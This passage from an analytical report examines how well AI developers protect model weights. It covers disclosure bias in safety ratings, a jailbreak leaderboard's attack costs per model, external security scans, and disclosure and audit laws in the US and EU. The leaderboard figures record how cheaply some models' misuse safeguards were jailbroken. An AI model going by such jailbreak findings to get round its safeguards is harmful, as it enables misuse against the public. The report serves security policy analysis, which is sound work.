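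The case against a link is somewhat stronger than the case for one. The case for a link needs a reason to set xAI aside, and much of its remaining support comes from Meta, whose low ratings can obviously be explained by its publishing model weights. Companies that disclose more information may also score higher and have more outspoken leaders without protecting their models any better, so even the match between high ratings and high estimates at the top of the list may have little to do with security.

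## What public information cannot show about security

A rating depends partly on how well a company protects its models and partly on how much it publishes. The second part, the disclosure effect, could alone produce a correlation as large as those between leaders' estimates and the Future of Life Institute's scores. Outsiders can rarely separate the two, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret and independent reviewers rarely check their claims. New rules in three American states and the European Union will make companies disclose more, though much of it only to regulators.

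### How disclosure alone can produce a correlation

Suppose that a rating has two ingredients:

**rating = 0.2 × security + 0.8 × disclosure**

Security is how hard the weights are to steal, and disclosure is how much the company publishes. Both have a variance of 1 across companies, and they are independent, so a company's openness doesn't help predict its security. Leaders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe correlate 0.5 with disclosure and 0 with security, so more worried leaders tend to run more open companies, but not more secure ones.

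The correlation between the estimates and the rating is the weighted sum of the two separate correlations, divided by the rating's standard deviation. The rating's variance is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so its standard deviation is about 0.825:

**(0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.825 ≈ 0.49**

An analyst would find a moderate link between leaders' fear of catastrophe and the rating, even though fear had no effect on security. The table shows the same calculation with other assumptions.

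| Correlation of estimates with security | Correlation of estimates with disclosure | Correlation of estimates with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The error can go either way. In the second row, fear improves security, but the rating barely reflects it. In the third, companies with more worried leaders have worse security, yet the rating still rises with the leaders' estimates. The first and last rows differ only in whether fear improves security, and telling 0.49 from 0.61 reliably would require data from about 200 companies, when only five are available.

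The assumption that security and disclosure are independent is probably too strong, since a company with good security has more to disclose. If the two correlated at 0.5, the rating would be a much better guide to security. But leaders' estimates would still correlate at 0.44 with the rating even if the estimates had no link to security.

The 0.8 and the 0.5 are invented, but the index allows a rough check of the 0.5. One of its six domains, Information Sharing, grades how openly companies publish. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The rank correlation between these grades and the ranking of companies by how concerned their leaders are is 0.36. Replacing 0.5 with 0.36 in the formula gives 0.35, which is between the 0.3 and 0.4 found for the overall scores.

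That match is suggestive at best. The grades come from the same index and make up a sixth of the overall score, and one of the domain's ten indicators covers leaders' own warnings. The same five companies also rank in almost the same order in the other domains, as they would if the more careful companies also published more. The July result can be explained without a link between fear and security.

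xAI is the awkward case for this explanation too. Musk talks about catastrophe more than almost any other chief executive, but his company publishes little. Whatever makes a leader outspoken does not always make the company open.

### Why companies reveal so little

Careful companies often withhold the most informative facts about their security, such as the limits on outgoing data or the number of people with access, because these would help a thief. For example, a thief who knew how much data could leave the servers each day without raising an alarm could stay just under the limit, rather than guess and risk setting off the alarm on the first day. Careless companies withhold these facts too, so outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart by what they leave out.

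The number of known breaches is also a poor guide. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company learns of the theft only if its monitoring catches it. Suppose one company suffers two intrusions a year and notices 80 per cent of them, while another suffers four and notices 10 per cent. If both reported every intrusion they noticed, the first would report an average of 1.6 a year and the second 0.4, so the company with fewer intrusions and better monitoring would look less secure.

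Independent auditors could examine a company's security in detail and publish only their conclusions, which would protect sensitive information. Such audits are rare, partly because testers need deep access to the systems that hold the weights, which is itself a risk. The company also normally chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides what to publish. There is no settled standard for these tests, and RAND did not intend its lists of measures to be one. The Future of Life Institute, which says it cannot assess spending on weight security, therefore has to rely on companies' unverified reports.

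An unanswered survey is even harder to interpret. xAI answered the institute's earlier surveys but not the 2026 one. Suppose that half of all companies have some safeguard, and that 80 per cent of those with it answer a survey, compared with 40 per cent of those without it. Out of 100 companies, 10 with the safeguard and 30 without it would not answer. Not answering would then be evidence that a company lacks the safeguard, but a quarter of the companies that didn't answer would have it.

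If a company has replied to the survey before, its old answers may be better evidence than its recent failure to reply, because a policy rarely disappears in six months. But a company might also stop replying because its answers had become embarrassing. No public information shows which applies to xAI, and because the survey barely covers security, xAI's failure to reply is very weak evidence of how well it protects its model weights.

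### Tests that need no cooperation

Outsiders can measure some things themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026 by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts, under the same conditions for each model.

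Testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24.

The word "security" in the leaderboard's name can mislead, because the tests cover safeguards against misuse by customers, not the protection of model weights against theft. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. Google may be an example, given Dean's guess that its weight security was better than its American rivals'.

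Weak safeguards make good weight security less useful against terrorists, because a terrorist who can get the same help from a public model for $24 has no reason to steal one. Weak safeguards matter less to a state that wants to study a model or train it further, because jailbreaking does not give it the weights.

The leaderboard's advantage is that a company's score does not depend on what the company publishes, but the scores offer little support for a link between leaders' fears and robustness. Across the four developers, the rank correlation between leaders' concern and robustness is −0.11 if Google DeepMind's leader counts as more worried than OpenAI's, and 0.21 if the order is reversed. With only four companies, neither figure is strong evidence.

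Outsiders cannot legally test a company's weight security directly, because trying to steal the weights without permission is a crime. The nearest legal substitute is a scan of the systems the company exposes to the internet. A scanner finds the addresses that belong to the company and records which services respond, whether they run outdated software and whether their encryption is properly set up. It can also search collections of leaked passwords for those of the company's staff.

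Scans would add evidence that doesn't depend on what companies disclose, and anyone could repeat them every month to see whether a company was improving. They would catch the kind of carelessness that left Anthropic's unpublished files open in March 2026. They are mostly relevant to RAND's security levels SL1 and SL2, where attackers look for easy ways in.

Outside scans would show almost nothing about the measures that distinguish SL3 and above. They cannot reveal how many employees can reach the weights, whether a second person has to approve access, or how fast data can leave the internal network. A company with a spy on its staff could still get a clean scan. Scores would also have to be adjusted for company size, because Google has far more systems online than Anthropic and would show more flaws even if it were equally careful. Systems that a company rents from a cloud provider complicate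 the count further.

### What American state laws will make public

Three states have passed laws that require large developers to describe how they protect their weights, but only California's requirement has taken effect. The laws cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The first, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), requires developers to publish a safety framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from outsiders and insiders.

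The law requires developers to describe their security practices and follow them, but it sets no minimum level of security, so a company with weak practices can comply. It also leaves "unreleased" undefined. The term most naturally covers any weights a developer has not published, including those of a model it sells through an API. A narrower reading would exclude a model's weights once the model went on sale, which is when many attackers first learn what it can do.

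Developers may black out whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. When they change a framework significantly, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This last rule would apply to a change like Anthropic's in 2025 to which employees its standard covers, and readers could at least compare the explanations.

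SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. False security claims about the framework therefore carry some legal risk, but California's Attorney General can act only if someone discovers that they are false. Employees may be the most likely to reveal this, and the law protects certain safety staff who report violations to the authorities.

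New York requires slightly more, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes developers describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and a new state office can make rules under it. How much the added requirement reveals will depend on that office and on how freely companies use redactions, which New York also allows.

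Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028 it requires a similar framework and a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has met its duties. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called it the only American AI law to require such an audit.

None of the three states requires a developer to report every theft of model weights. A theft must be reported only if it results in death or injury, or if the stolen model later causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a leading model and used it quietly, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to tell anyone.

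When an incident qualifies, the company must report it to the state within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but the summaries leave out company names, so they could not be used to rank companies.

### What the EU's code sends to the regulator

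The European Union asks developers for more precise information about security but makes less of it public. The safety chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign it to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI, for example, had not said publicly which attackers it aimed to stop by August 2025.

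Signatories must then meet the goal with the security measures the code lists or with alternatives that achieve the same purpose. The duty lasts from development until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Companies choose their own Security Goal, so the code does not guarantee protection against states. But they have to consider their models' current and expected abilities when they set it, and the risk of theft has to be acceptable before they proceed. A company selling a model that could help build weapons would have trouble justifying a goal that protects only against amateurs.

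It would have to justify itself to the EU's AI Office, though, not to the public. Developers send the office a report on each model before they put it on the market. They publish high-level summaries of these reports and of their frameworks only when that is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code must also tell the office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The theft of a leading model's weights would presumably count even if nobody was hurt, which would make the European rule much stricter than the American ones.

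Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power under the AI Act to request further information from the developers of such models, including about security practices they have never described in public. Its officials may soon know which developers are well protected, while scorecard publishers still have to infer this from public information.

| Rule | What the public can see | What goes only to the regulator |
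|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework with redactions, and yearly incident summaries without names from 2027 | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from using models inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | A detailed framework with redactions, and yearly incident summaries without names from 2028 | The same kinds of report as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A framework with redactions and an audit summary with a redacted audit report from 2028, and yearly incident summaries without names from 2029 | The same kinds of report as in California |
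| EU code of practice | High-level summaries, when needed to reduce risks | Full model reports and notices of serious breaches |

### What an Illinois audit can find

Of these measures, only the Illinois audits will regularly give the public an independent finding about named companies. Auditors will have access to all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted framework, but a developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer pays the auditor's fee, which cannot depend on the result, and neither may otherwise have a financial interest in the other.

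The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any important departures and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois automatically receives only the redacted copy, so if a developer blacked out the passages on weight security, state officials might know no more than the public about what those passages said.

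Even a full report would show only whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its model weights are safe. Weight security is one of ten subjects the framework covers, and the law does not require the auditor to reach a separate conclusion about it.

The method also favors companies that promise little. An auditor can find almost no departures from a framework that claims only "appropriate" security. Anthropic listed more than 100 new security controls when it adopted its ASL-3 protections. If it had written each of them into its framework, and each had a 1 per cent chance of lapsing during the year, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 63 per cent. An auditor might overlook a small lapse, but readers who counted departures could rank the more careful company lower. They would need to read the audit alongside the framework to see how much the company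 had promised.

The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. A federal replacement would not necessarily be weaker. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

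The Illinois General Assembly let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the state's own. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of how companies assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. The condition does not mention audits of weight security, so a federal law whose audits left it out might still qualify.
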